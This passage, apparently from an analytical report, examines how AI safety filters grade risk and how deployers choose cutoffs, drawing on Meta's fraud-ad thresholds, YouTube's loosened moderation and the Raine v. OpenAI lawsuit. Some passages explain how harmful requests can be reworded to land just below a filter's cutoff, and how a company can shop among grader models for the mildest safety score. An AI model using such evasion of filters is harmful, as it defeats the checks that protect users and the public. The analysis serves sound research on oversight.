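| Harsher grades, "high only" | 2.0 | 50% | 5,000 | 22,523 |

Although the vendor made its grades stricter, 1,915 more harmful requests pass than before, because the deployer can only move its cutoff by a whole grade, which is twice as far as the vendor moved the boundaries. If the vendor had lowered the boundaries by a full point, "high only" would have started at 1.5 and the deployer's filter would have been exactly as strict as it was originally.

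Lenient grading is less likely to be corrected than harsh grading, so it may last longer even if vendors feel equal pressure toward both. Harsh grading annoys people until somebody changes the setting. Raising the boundaries makes a deployer's dashboard look better, as in the earlier example, so few deployers would have a reason to look into it.

### How to tell which pressure is winning

An independent tester could run the same messages through the filter after every update. If more of them come out as safe or low, the filter has become more lenient, and if fewer do, it has become harsher. The test wouldn't show whether the change was deliberate, since retraining can shift grades in either direction by accident.

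The timing of changes in grades would help identify the motive. Commercial pressure would be a more plausible motive if grades became milder after a cheaper rival appeared or large customers complained, especially in the categories that drew the most complaints. Fear of blame would be more plausible if grades became harsher soon after a lawsuit or scandal, and only for the type of harm involved. One such case would be weak evidence, so it would be important to check whether several vendors showed the same pattern.

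An auditor with access to a vendor's internal records could run a test like Griffin and Tang's. If the vendor adjusts the grades that its classifier's scores imply, the auditor could check which grades changed and in which direction. Honest corrections should raise some grades and lower others, and human reviewers should agree with them. Adjustments made to please customers would mostly move content from just above the default cutoff to just below it, and reviewers would still find that content harmful.

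Deployers' settings are another clue, but they can expose harsh grading much more easily than lenient grading. If a vendor grades too harshly, many customers should loosen their cutoffs soon after an update. If it grades too leniently, most would probably keep their cutoffs, as they would if the grades were right.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The pressure to inflate should be weaker for AI filters than in these four cases, none of which involves one. A bond issuer pays for a rating of its own bond and shows it to investors, whereas a deployer pays for grades of other people's messages or a model's replies and usually keeps them private. The person who wrote the message rarely pays for the grade or sees it. And while an issuer can't change what AAA means, a deployer who wants less blocking can loosen the cutoff.

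That last difference disappears when a rule refers to the grade by name. Becker and Milbourn point out that regulations and contracts use ratings to limit which bonds many investors may hold, which makes the ratings valuable to issuers. Microsoft's approval rule for Azure has a similar effect, because a customer without approval to let through content graded high would benefit if Microsoft graded some of it medium. If a law or contract required products to block "medium and above", many more deployers would have a reason to prefer a lenient vendor.

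Cloud companies also grade their own products, which rating agencies don't. Google's filter grades replies from Google's Gemini models, so a harsh grade reflects badly on another Google product. Film ratings work similarly, since the studios' own association issues them. Google may therefore have a motive to grade leniently, but that isn't evidence that it has done so.

The marketplace explanation probably applies least. Employers inflated ratings because they didn't want to harm a particular worker. People who label messages to train a filter usually don't know who wrote them, and their labels don't affect the writer. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation in impersonal settings, such as product reviews on Amazon.

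Of the evidence discussed so far, Pozzobon and colleagues' test of Perspective comes closest to measuring inflation in an AI filter. But Perspective was free, so its milder scores are weak evidence about what vendors do when leniency would win them customers.

### Can a language model be a lenient grader?

A language model that grades text earns no fees and has no worker to feel sorry for, but it can still learn leniency from the people whose ratings it was trained on. Filippas and colleagues could detect inflation in employers' ratings because they trained their model on early comments, so it kept applying the early standard as employers became more lenient. A model trained on comments from 2015 would have learned to give "terrible" work more than two stars. A filter that a vendor retrains on recent human labels could inherit inflation in the same way.

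Whoever chooses the grading model can also make the grades more lenient. Models differ widely in how many harmful messages they miss, as Yibo Hu found, and even the layout of the instructions can change how strict a model is. A company that wants a good safety score could try several models and prompts and report the mildest result, much as an issuer shops for a credit rating. If three independent graders each had a 30 percent chance of passing a borderline reply, the chance of at least one pass would again be 66 percent. Language models often make the same mistakes, so extra attempts would probably help the company less than this, but each one costs far less than a credit rating.

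## What happens to content near a grade boundary?

Lenient grading moves a whole band of messages across a grade boundary, but a tiny difference in score can be enough to move a single message that lies close to one. If the boundary is also the deployer's cutoff, this can create a cliff effect, where the filter lets one message through and blocks another that is almost identical.

In Google's sample outputs, two replies with similar severity scores get different grades. The filter grades one low, with a score of 0.285 for hate speech, and the other medium, with a score of 0.308 for harassment. The samples are only illustrations, they concern different kinds of harm, and Google doesn't give the exact boundaries. But if medium begins at the same score for both, a difference of 0.023 is enough to change the grade. The filter also grades a score of 0.434 as medium, so the much larger increase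 from 0.308 to 0.434 doesn't change the grade.

Google's guide describes these scores as rounded to one decimal place, although its samples show more digits. After rounding, both scores would be 0.3, so a deployer would see the same number with two different grades.

The filter blocks every request just above the cutoff and allows every request just below it, even though their risk is nearly the same. In the two-curve model, with 1 percent of requests harmful and a cutoff of 1.5, a request that scores 1.45 has a 2.4 percent chance of being harmful, and one that scores 1.55 has a 2.9 percent chance.

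### When noise decides

A risk score is a measurement, and it contains noise. Suppose a user could put the same request in many slightly different ways. The scores would scatter around some average s, and if they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a filter with cutoff t blocks the request with probability

P = 1 − Φ((t − s) / σ)

If the average is 0.1 below the cutoff and σ is 0.2, this is 1 − Φ(0.5), or 31 percent. The noise figure is invented, but the pattern is the same for any amount of noise:

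| Average score | Chance that the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| 0.4 below the cutoff | 2% |
| 0.2 below | 16% |
| 0.1 below | 31% |
| At the cutoff | 50% |
| 0.1 above | 69% |
| 0.2 above | 84% |
| 0.4 above | 98% |

Across many users, noise turns the cliff into a slope. Each user still gets all or nothing.

Rewording changes the outcome because the classifier scores the words, not the intention behind them. A question about what to do after cutting yourself while chopping onions will probably get a lower self-harm score than the same question without the onions, though both askers want first aid. Context can also be hard for people to judge. On a press call in November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that reviewers may have to work out whether a post uses a slur to attack someone or to condemn the slur (Facebook, 2018).

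Repeating a prompt can also change the outcome. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, but a chatbot usually writes a new reply, so the filter scores different text.

This is likely to look arbitrary to users, who see that the filter blocked their question and allowed a friend's but can't see that the two scores were almost equal. An appeal that repeats the check with fresh noise wouldn't help much. It would release 69 percent of the blocked requests whose average score is 0.1 below the cutoff, but also 31 percent of those whose average score is 0.1 above it. People who kept appealing would do better than people who gave up on the same request. A useful appeal has to add information, such as the rest of the conversation or a person's judgment of what the user wanted.

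### Why cases pile up at a line

The variation in scores described so far is accidental. When someone can influence a score and gains from landing on one side of a boundary, cases may pile up just on that side, which economists call bunching.

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy gets worse, and mandatory fuel economy labels also change in steps. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that ratings bunched where cars just qualified for better treatment, because carmakers adjusted the ratings precisely.

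Restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County show that bunching can come from the inspectors who give the scores. Inspectors start at 100 points and deduct some for each violation. A restaurant with 90 or more posts an A in its window, and one with 80 to 89 posts a B. In *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, Makofske (2017) analysed 140,163 inspections of 44,516 restaurants. The most common score was 90. The number of inspections at each score declined from 86 to 89, jumped at 90 and fell sharply at 91.

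That pattern alone doesn't prove manipulation, because restaurants might do just enough to earn an A. Makofske therefore used eleven violations for which the inspector deducts either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. Sometimes that choice decides the letter grade and sometimes it doesn't, as in these two invented cases:

| Points lost for other violations | Score if the inspector deducts 4 | Score if the inspector deducts 2 |
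|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88 (B) | 90 (A) |
| 6 | 90 (A) | 92 (A) |

The second restaurant is slightly cleaner, so an honest inspector should be at least as likely to give it the smaller deduction. In the real data, inspectors chose the smaller deduction about 57 percent of the time when the letter grade wasn't at stake and about 74 percent when it was. When Makofske compared inspections of the same restaurant, the relative increase was roughly 40 percent.

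Makofske estimates that inspectors manipulated as many as 5,921 scores, or 27 percent of those where the inspector's choice could change the letter grade. Several details suggest that inspectors, rather than restaurants, were responsible. Leniency nearly doubled for hand washing and glove use, which restaurants can easily get right while an inspector is watching. About two thirds of the restaurants that got an A in such a close case did so only once, which would be odd if they were aiming for a score of 90. Half of the suspicious scores came from 40 of the county's 283 postcode areas, though those 40 had only a quarter of the inspections.

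In 2017 the county added a 3-point penalty for restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) reports that in cases where this newly put the letter grade at stake, the smaller deduction became 46 percent more likely. Some inspectors didn't respond to letter grades, but they often gave the smaller deduction in every situation. The inspectors who adjusted scores near a grade boundary were generally the stricter ones. So grading can be inaccurate even when scores don't bunch near a boundary.

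People who label messages for a safety filter could behave like these inspectors. If they know that most deployers block "medium and above", they may choose "low" for a message they would personally allow. A vendor could test this by hiding the default cutoff from half of its labellers and comparing the two groups' grades.

### Does content near the line attract more attention?

Writers have a reason to stay just inside a rule if readers reward them for it. Zuckerberg said this on the 2018 call and in a note published the same day (reproduced in Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). According to the note, Facebook's research suggested that people engage more with content on average as it gets close to the line, "no matter where we draw the lines", even when they later say they didn't like it. The pattern held for almost every category, including revealing photos and posts that were offensive without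 breaking the hate speech rules. Zuckerberg concluded that moving the line wouldn't remove the incentive.

The note gives no figures for the effect, which has two possible explanations. People may engage more with more provocative posts, in which case the most popular permitted posts would always be those nearest the line, even if nobody cared where it was. Or the line itself may matter, for example because readers enjoy what is almost forbidden. A platform could test this by moving the line and checking whether engagement with the same kind of post changed.

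The best later experiment tests only whether provocative content raises engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 742 people who installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group of them, the extension spent six weeks hiding posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.3 on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. That group spent 9 percent less time on Facebook and saw 27 percent fewer adverts there. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which fits Zuckerberg's remark that people engage with things they dislike. But the extension hid mildly and extremely toxic text alike, so the experiment can't show whether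 engagement peaks near a policy line.

Observational studies give a less tidy picture:

- On Reddit, replies were most numerous for comments that were either normal or very toxic, according to *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024). A steady rise towards the line would look different.
- On Twitter, toxic conversations were longer but had fewer participants. Among the toxic conversations, however, more toxicity went with more participants, as *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) reports from more than 85,300 conversations.
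- Across seven platforms, *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news* found that a given user's lower-quality news posts got more engagement on average than their better ones.
- *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites leaked Facebook analyses in which highly engaging political and health content was of low quality. It also cites two studies in which feeds in order of time contained a larger share of low-quality content than feeds ranked by engagement.

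These studies cover public posts, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader. The studies didn't measure whether users prefer replies that score just below a filter's cutoff.

### Has bunching appeared in AI filters?

The closest test is in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which found no bunching in a live Facebook classifier. The study covered 412 million public comments by adult US users. The classifier scores how likely a comment is to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. If the score is above one cutoff, Facebook hides the comment from the default view. If it is above a second, higher cutoff, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the writer.

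If writers had adjusted their comments to avoid these penalties, unusually many comments would have scored just below a cutoff and unusually few just above it. A statistical test found no significant sign of this pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues hadn't expected any, since writers don't know what score a comment will get. The test also wouldn't detect writers who toned down their comments enough to score well below the cutoff.

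This evidence is about comments on a social network, not filters on AI models. Chatbot users rarely see risk scores either, but developers often do. A developer who keeps revising a product until the filter stops blocking its replies could create a pile-up without meaning to evade the filter. Some users may also adapt on purpose once they learn roughly what a filter allows. A pile-up would look the same whether people were rewording harmless questions or harmful ones, so somebody would have to read the messages to tell which.

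If people deliberately adapted harmful requests to score just below a filter's cutoff, the filter would become less strict even though its classifier, grade boundaries and cutoff stayed the same. In the two-curve model, if a fifth of the harmful requests that would have scored between 1.5 and 2.0 scored just below 1.5 instead, recall at "medium and above" would fall from 69 to 65 percent.

### Every yes-or-no rule has a boundary

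Any filter that must either block or allow each message will treat some similar messages differently. Exams have the same problem. A student who misses the pass mark by one point fails, and an exam board that lowers the mark only moves the problem to other students.

The deployer still influences how many people are near the cliff. This table counts the requests that score within 0.1 of each cutoff in the two-curve model, out of a million requests of which 1 percent are harmful:

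| Filter blocks | Requests within 0.1 of the cutoff | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Low and above | 69,900 | 260 (0.4%) |
| Medium and above | 26,400 | 703 (3%) |
| High only | 4,200 | 703 (17%) |

The strictest setting produces nearly 17 times as many close calls as the loosest, and almost all of them are harmless requests. Close calls are rare at the loosest setting but much more likely to involve real harm. Complaints about arbitrary blocks should therefore be most common in strict products, while each mistake near the cutoff matters more in a loose product.

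### Making the step smaller

A deployer can also reduce the difference in treatment on either side of the cutoff. Instead of only blocking or allowing content, the product could show a warning, send the message to a human reviewer or have the model write a safer version of its reply. Each option adds a boundary, but crossing it affects the user less.

Social networks already do something similar. Zuckerberg's remedy for borderline posts was to show them to fewer people the closer they came to the line, so that their reach falls gradually instead of all at once. Gillespie recounts YouTube's January 2019 announcement that it would recommend borderline videos less, and notes that such policies get little public discussion. Users also have difficulty appealing a penalty they don't notice.

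Facebook's system of hiding and deleting shows what a middle step can do. Comments just above and just below a cutoff are nearly the same, so the cliff works like an experiment. Scores don't fully determine what happens, because users can also report comments and other systems can prevent a deletion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore calculated

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour / jump in the chance of deletion

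where both jumps are measured at the cutoff. If later violations fall by 0.06 per user there and the chance of deletion rises by 50 percentage points, each deletion prevents 0.12 violations. The next table gives the actual estimates. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, and short threads had no more than 20 comments beforehand.

| | Effect of deletion | Average just below the cutoff |
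|---|---|---|
| Violations in short threads | −0.95 | 1.5 |
| Comments in short threads | −13.2 | 27.7 |
| Violations by first-time offenders within 7 days | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| Comments by first-time offenders within 7 days | −4.6 | 13 |

Deletion cut violations by first-time offenders roughly in half. Over 28 days, the reduction in violations persisted, while the drop in commenting faded. This somewhat eases the fear that people will break more rules after a penalty they consider unfair. Hiding had small, statistically insignificant effects on all these outcomes.

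The result suggests that a milder response may not change behaviour, though hiding a comment still reduces how many people see it. Deletion also came with a warning, so the study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the removal.

For an AI filter, a warning could greatly reduce the effect of noise. Suppose the product warns the user whenever the score is within 0.3 of the old cutoff, and blocks only above that band. With the same noise as before, a request near the cutoff would have these chances:

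| Average score | Blocked with one cutoff | Blocked with a warning band | Warned | Allowed without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 below | 31% | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| 0.1 above | 69% | 16% | 82% | 2% |

The filter now almost never blocks the first request by mistake. It usually lets the second through with a warning, so the product is looser for anyone willing to ignore warnings. The drug alerts described earlier are a reason for caution, since doctors at one hospital overrode even most of the "very severe" ones.

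Human review could reduce both kinds of error, but it takes a lot of work. In a 2018 note, Zuckerberg put the error rate of Facebook's reviewers at more than one in ten for some content. If reviewers with a 10 percent error rate read the 26,400 requests within 0.1 of the "medium and above" cutoff, they would misjudge about 2,640 of them.

| Requests within 0.1 of the cutoff | Filter alone | Human review |
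|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 11,900 | 2,600 |
| Harmful requests that pass | 343 | 70 |

These reviewers would make far fewer mistakes than the filter, but the estimated error rate is too low for the hardest cases. Someone chatting with an AI model usually won't wait for a reviewer, so review suits appeals and slower products better than live conversation.

Rewriting a borderline reply to make it safer avoids the wait. In Google's sample about the stubbed toe, the model could offer milder insults instead of an empty reply. For a question about cleaning products, it could explain which ones to keep apart and leave out anything that would help someone cause harm. Rewriting depends on the model recognising which part of a reply is dangerous, and the Facebook study didn't test it. A deployer could test it by randomly assigning borderline replies to be blocked or rewritten, then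 having people judge how helpful and harmful the results are.

How sharply a filter's response should change at a cutoff depends on the harm. If the filter warns about a possible insult instead of blocking it, little is lost if the filter was right, and the user avoids a needless block if it was wrong. A warning offers almost no protection against instructions that could kill many people, so a deployer may reasonably go straight from allowing content to blocking it and accept many wrongly blocked questions.

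## Who chooses the cutoff, and what do they gain by loosening it?

The number of wrong blocks worth accepting to stop one dangerous reply depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who is harmed. With most commercial filters, the deployer chooses the cutoff within limits the vendor sets. A looser cutoff gives the deployer happier customers, while much of the harm from missed content falls on other people.

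### The cost rule

Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong block (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Allowing the message has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an insult is twice as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless message, the filter should block when the probability of an insult exceeds one third. For instructions for a weapon, where a miss might be 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the cutoff should be about 0.01 percent. One cutoff can't suit both, so vendors have a good reason to offer a separate setting for each kind of harm.

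The rule needs a true probability, so a deployer whose filter is badly calibrated can't simply compare its scores with the result. In the two-curve model, we can calculate the probability. With a base rate of 1 percent, the odds that a request with score x is harmful are e^(2x − 2) / 99. Setting these odds equal to C_FP / C_FN gives the best cutoff score:

t = 1 + ½ × ln(99 × C_FP / C_FN)

### Whose costs count?

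Suppose a miss harms society as a whole 100 times as much as a wrong block does, but the deployer bears only a tenth of that harm, and victims and the public bear the rest. The deployer bears all the harm from wrong blocks, because customers leave. The table gives the total harm from both kinds of mistake per 1,000 requests, counting the harm from one wrong block as one unit.

| Filter blocks | Cost to society | Cost to the deployer |
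|---|---|---|
| Low and above | 372 | 312 |
| Medium and above | 375 | 97 |
| High only | 698 | 75 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 |

The two stricter settings are almost equally good for society, and "high only" costs society nearly twice as much as either. But the deployer's own costs are lowest at "high only". Moving there from "medium and above" saves the deployer about 22 units and adds about 345 units of harm to everyone else.

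If the cutoff can be set at any score, society would want blocking to start at about 1.0, where the filter catches 84 percent of harmful requests. The deployer would want it to start at about 2.15, where the filter catches 44 percent.

A deployer can have reason to choose a stricter setting even if it bears only part of the harm. Moving from "medium and above" to "high only" frees about 16 harmless requests for each extra harmful one that passes, so the deployer gains only if letting one harmful request through hurts it less than wrongly blocking 16 harmless ones. A deployer that bore 16 percent of the harm instead of 10 would have no reason to make the move. These thresholds come from invented figures, but a fairly small change in the deployer's share of the harm could also change the best setting for a real product.

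A deployer's self-interest can also make a filter too strict. A school whose pupils can't switch to another chatbot loses little when the filter blocks a harmless question, but one dangerous reply could cause a scandal. If the school bore all the harm from misses and only a tenth of the harm from wrong blocks, it would want a cutoff of about −0.16, which blocks 56 percent of harmless requests.

### Complaints come from one side

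A deployer that cares about everyone its filter affects can still set the cutoff too loosely, because wrong blocks lead to complaints and cancelled subscriptions, while most misses go unseen. Even a victim may never learn which product was involved.

Suppose the deployer counts harm to others in full, but learns of half its wrong blocks and only one miss in twenty. It is then ten times as likely to learn of a wrong block as of a miss. If it adds up only the mistakes it knows about, a miss that is as bad as 100 wrong blocks will seem only as bad as ten. It will therefore choose "high only", as does the deployer that bears a tenth of the harm.

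Reporting misses only helps if the operator acts on the reports. Staff at Meta estimated in 2023 that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these reports, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz described in a November 2025 Reuters investigation.

### The case for loosening

Wrong blocks do damage, and there can be many of them. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of items a day, so it was probably making at least 200,000 mistakes daily.

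A filter may wrongly block the people it is meant to protect. The digital rights group EFF (2025) supported Meta's loosening partly because automated flagging had made many mistakes, and pointed to a report that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Twitch's AutoMod made the same kind of mistake in the test described earlier. A strict cutoff on a chatbot could similarly stop someone from asking about abuse they have suffered.

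Deployers often know things about their users that the vendor can't. A company whose chatbot serves only its own nurses can expect far fewer malicious questions about overdoses than a public chatbot would get. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and the deployer counts all the harm from misses. The costs per 1,000 requests are then:

| Filter blocks | Cost to society at a base rate of 0.1% |
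|---|---|
| Low and above | 315 |
| Medium and above | 98 |
| High only | 75 |
| Nothing | 100 |

"High only" is now the best setting for society, and the costs are almost the same as those for the deployer that ignored nine tenths of the harm. A loose setting is therefore weak evidence of a deployer's motives. To tell whether the setting is justified, we'd need to know how much of the product's traffic is harmful.

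A deployer could easily misjudge how many of its users' requests are harmful. It may assume that its users are harmless because it never hears about misses, and its users may change. If people blocked by stricter products move to a looser one, the looser product's base rate of harmful requests rises. At a base rate of 2 percent, loosening the cutoff from "medium and above" to "high only" would let through only about 8 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one, half as many as before.

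The argument for loosening the cutoff is strongest where the harm is mild or falls mainly on the person who chose to see the content. An adult who wants violent fiction can reasonably accept the risk of reading something unpleasant, but the target of a planned fraud or attack hasn't agreed to any risk.

### Why did Meta ban advertisers only at 95 percent?

The best evidence of how operators set cutoffs when money is at stake comes from large online platforms. These platforms are usually both vendor and deployer, because they build the classifier and set its cutoff. The Meta and YouTube cases below concern the moderation of adverts, posts and videos, not language model safety filters.

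According to the documents Reuters saw, Meta's automated systems estimated the probability that an advertiser was committing fraud, and Meta banned the advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95 percent. Likely scammers below the cutoff had to bid more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta called these surcharges "penalty bids".

If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, the cost rule would justify a 95 percent cutoff when a wrongful ban did 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster in place (0.95 / 0.05). Some caution makes sense because a ban can badly hurt an honest small business. Penalty bids make 95 percent easier to defend because they already discourage some fraud, leaving less for a ban to prevent. But it is hard to see how a wrongful ban could harm the public 19 times as much as a fraud that empties people's savings.

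A cutoff this high can also miss much of what a filter is meant to catch. In the two-curve model, blocking only requests with at least a 95 percent probability of being harmful would catch about three in every thousand harmful requests. Meta's system probably separates fraudsters from honest advertisers much better than the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, since it can use evidence from many adverts by the same advertiser, but Reuters did not report what share of fraudsters it catches.

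The sums involved were large:

| Meta's internal estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Share of 2024 revenue from adverts for scams and banned goods | 10.1%, or about $16 billion |
| "Higher risk" scam adverts shown to users | 15 billion a day |
| Annual revenue from those scam adverts | About $7 billion |
| Fines it expected | Up to $1 billion |

These figures expose a gap in the cost rule, which assumes that a correct block costs the operator nothing. When Meta correctly bans a fraudster, it loses the fraudster's payments. Let R be the revenue from an advert and H the part of the harm that the operator would bear if the advert were fraudulent. Blocking then pays only when

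p > R / H

If H is smaller than R, blocking loses money even when the fraud is certain. Meta would have been in that position if it counted only the expected fines. According to one of the documents, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with "higher legal risk", which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement over them.

Meta did remove many scam adverts, so fines can't have been its only concern. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that users, legitimate advertisers and Meta itself don't want scams on its platforms. A chatbot deployer usually earns very little from any single harmful request, so losing revenue from correct blocks should matter less for AI filters.

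In early 2025, Meta also told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. The manager in charge noted that the limit covered both scam adverts and harmless ones blocked by mistake, so even correct blocks counted against it. If the team had used the whole limit on "higher risk" scams, it could have cut Meta's revenue from those scams by only about 4 percent.

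Stone said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give his account some support, because the company planned a much larger reduction, cutting the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. But the limit may have applied to only one team's work.

Meta was also more lenient with advertisers who spent more. It blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In China, when automated systems flagged adverts bought through Meta's main agencies, the adverts stayed up until a person had reviewed them. Staff noted that this delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences.

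Reuters reported in December 2025 that a special team at Meta had cut banned adverts from 19 to 9 percent of the company's Chinese revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

Stone called the documents "a selective view" and the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He gave no corrected figure. He also said penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total revenue, which is evidence against the idea that Meta introduced them to earn more from fraud.

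Meta also said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the adverts Meta removed, so it doesn't show what share of all scam adverts the company caught.

Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's work against abusive advertising, told Fortune that outsiders have little insight into what the company does to reduce scams (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). In the same article, he suggested that Meta drop the agencies whose adverts break the rules most often. Meta could do that without changing the cutoff for individual advertisers.

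Meta's legal risk from missing scam adverts may now be rising. Rhode Island sued the company over such adverts on October 22, 2026, the first US state to do so, after California's Santa Clara County brought a similar case in May. Meta calls the suit "unfounded", as Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*. The state draws on the Reuters investigation, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, so the lawsuit does not yet independently confirm that investigation's findings.

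A day before Rhode Island sued, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading users over privacy. That is more than three times the annual revenue Meta attributed to "higher risk" scam adverts. If courts awarded a similar amount over scams, fines would exceed revenue in Meta's comparison.

### What happened after Meta raised its thresholds?

In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would focus its filters on illegal and severe violations and wait for user reports before acting on milder ones. He also said the filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content", according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. Requiring higher confidence means raising the cutoff, and Meta later confirmed "raising the thresholds of our automated systems".

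Meta says its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August they had fallen by more than 75 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the first figure.

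Part of this fall would have happened even if Meta's decisions had become no more accurate. If a company makes 15 mistakes in 100 removals, it will make 7 or 8 in 50 removals at the same accuracy. Social Media Today makes this point, and Facebook did remove much less, taking down 3.4 million items for hateful content in the first quarter, the lowest number since 2018.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, adjusts for the smaller number of removals. Meta's December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80 to 90 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figures at about 91 and 92 percent by the middle of 2026. Removals have therefore probably become more accurate, but by less than the fall in American mistakes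 suggests. Precision also tends to rise whenever an operator loosens a cutoff, so the improvement doesn't show that the change was worth the additional violations missed.

To judge the misses, we need prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears on its platforms. Meta reports that prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of harm. The main exception on Facebook was violent and graphic content:

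| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

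The first increase is the best evidence that the higher thresholds let more through, because Meta lists its effort to reduce mistakes as one cause. The larger increase later in 2025 is much harder to interpret, because measured prevalence would rise if reviewers began to label more posts as violent, even if users saw the same posts.

Changing the rules causes the opposite problem. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to permit some posts it used to remove. Those posts no longer count towards prevalence, so the figure for hate speech could stay flat while people saw more of what the old policy banned. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) argues that the first-quarter figures therefore probably don't reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms.

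### YouTube's higher tolerance

YouTube loosened a different kind of cutoff, one that human moderators apply. It used to remove a video that was "in the public interest", such as a political discussion, if a quarter of the content broke its rules. From December 18, 2024, it told moderators that such a video could stay up even if half the content did.

YouTube didn't announce the change. The New York Times found it in training material for moderators and reported it in June 2025, in an article The Star republished as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025). Moderators were also told to refer doubtful cases to their superiors instead of removing the video, which would make removals rarer even if the limit stayed the same.

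YouTube spokeswoman Nicole Bell replied that the company updates its guidance as public discussion changes and still aims to limit "egregious harm". The company removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content in the first quarter of 2025, 22 percent more than a year earlier. But removals can rise because people upload more hateful videos, so we can't infer from the increase whether moderation became stricter or looser.

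YouTube's possible gains go beyond advertising. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that looser rules save platforms money on moderation and keep more content up for users to engage with. They also protect YouTube from attacks by politicians who objected to its earlier removals. But the change also has a reasonable public justification, because the old rules had led YouTube to take down recordings of local council meetings.

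### What did OpenAI's self-harm scores lead to?

The lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI concerns a chatbot, so it is closer to AI filters than the platform cases are. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system gave every message he sent a probability score for self-harm, but that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

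The family gives these counts of the messages that the system flagged:

| Score for self-harm | Messages |
|---|---|
| Any flagged message | 377 |
| Over 50% | 181 |
| Over 90% | 23 |

If these numbers are right, the system was fairly sensitive, since it flagged messages with scores of 50 percent or less. Even a cutoff of 90 percent would have triggered a response 23 times. The alleged failure therefore lies mainly in what OpenAI did with the scores, and a stricter cutoff would not have helped if OpenAI did nothing when a message crossed it.

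The family also says that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. A filter that scores each message separately wouldn't detect that trend.

It is harder to say what OpenAI should have done at each score. The scores estimate whether a message is about self-harm, which many people discuss without being in immediate danger. Cutting off someone who is asking for support could hurt them, and involving other people has drawbacks too. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert cited in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, warned that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. Under the cost rule, a milder response, such as showing a crisis line, can begin at a much lower probability than a call to the police.

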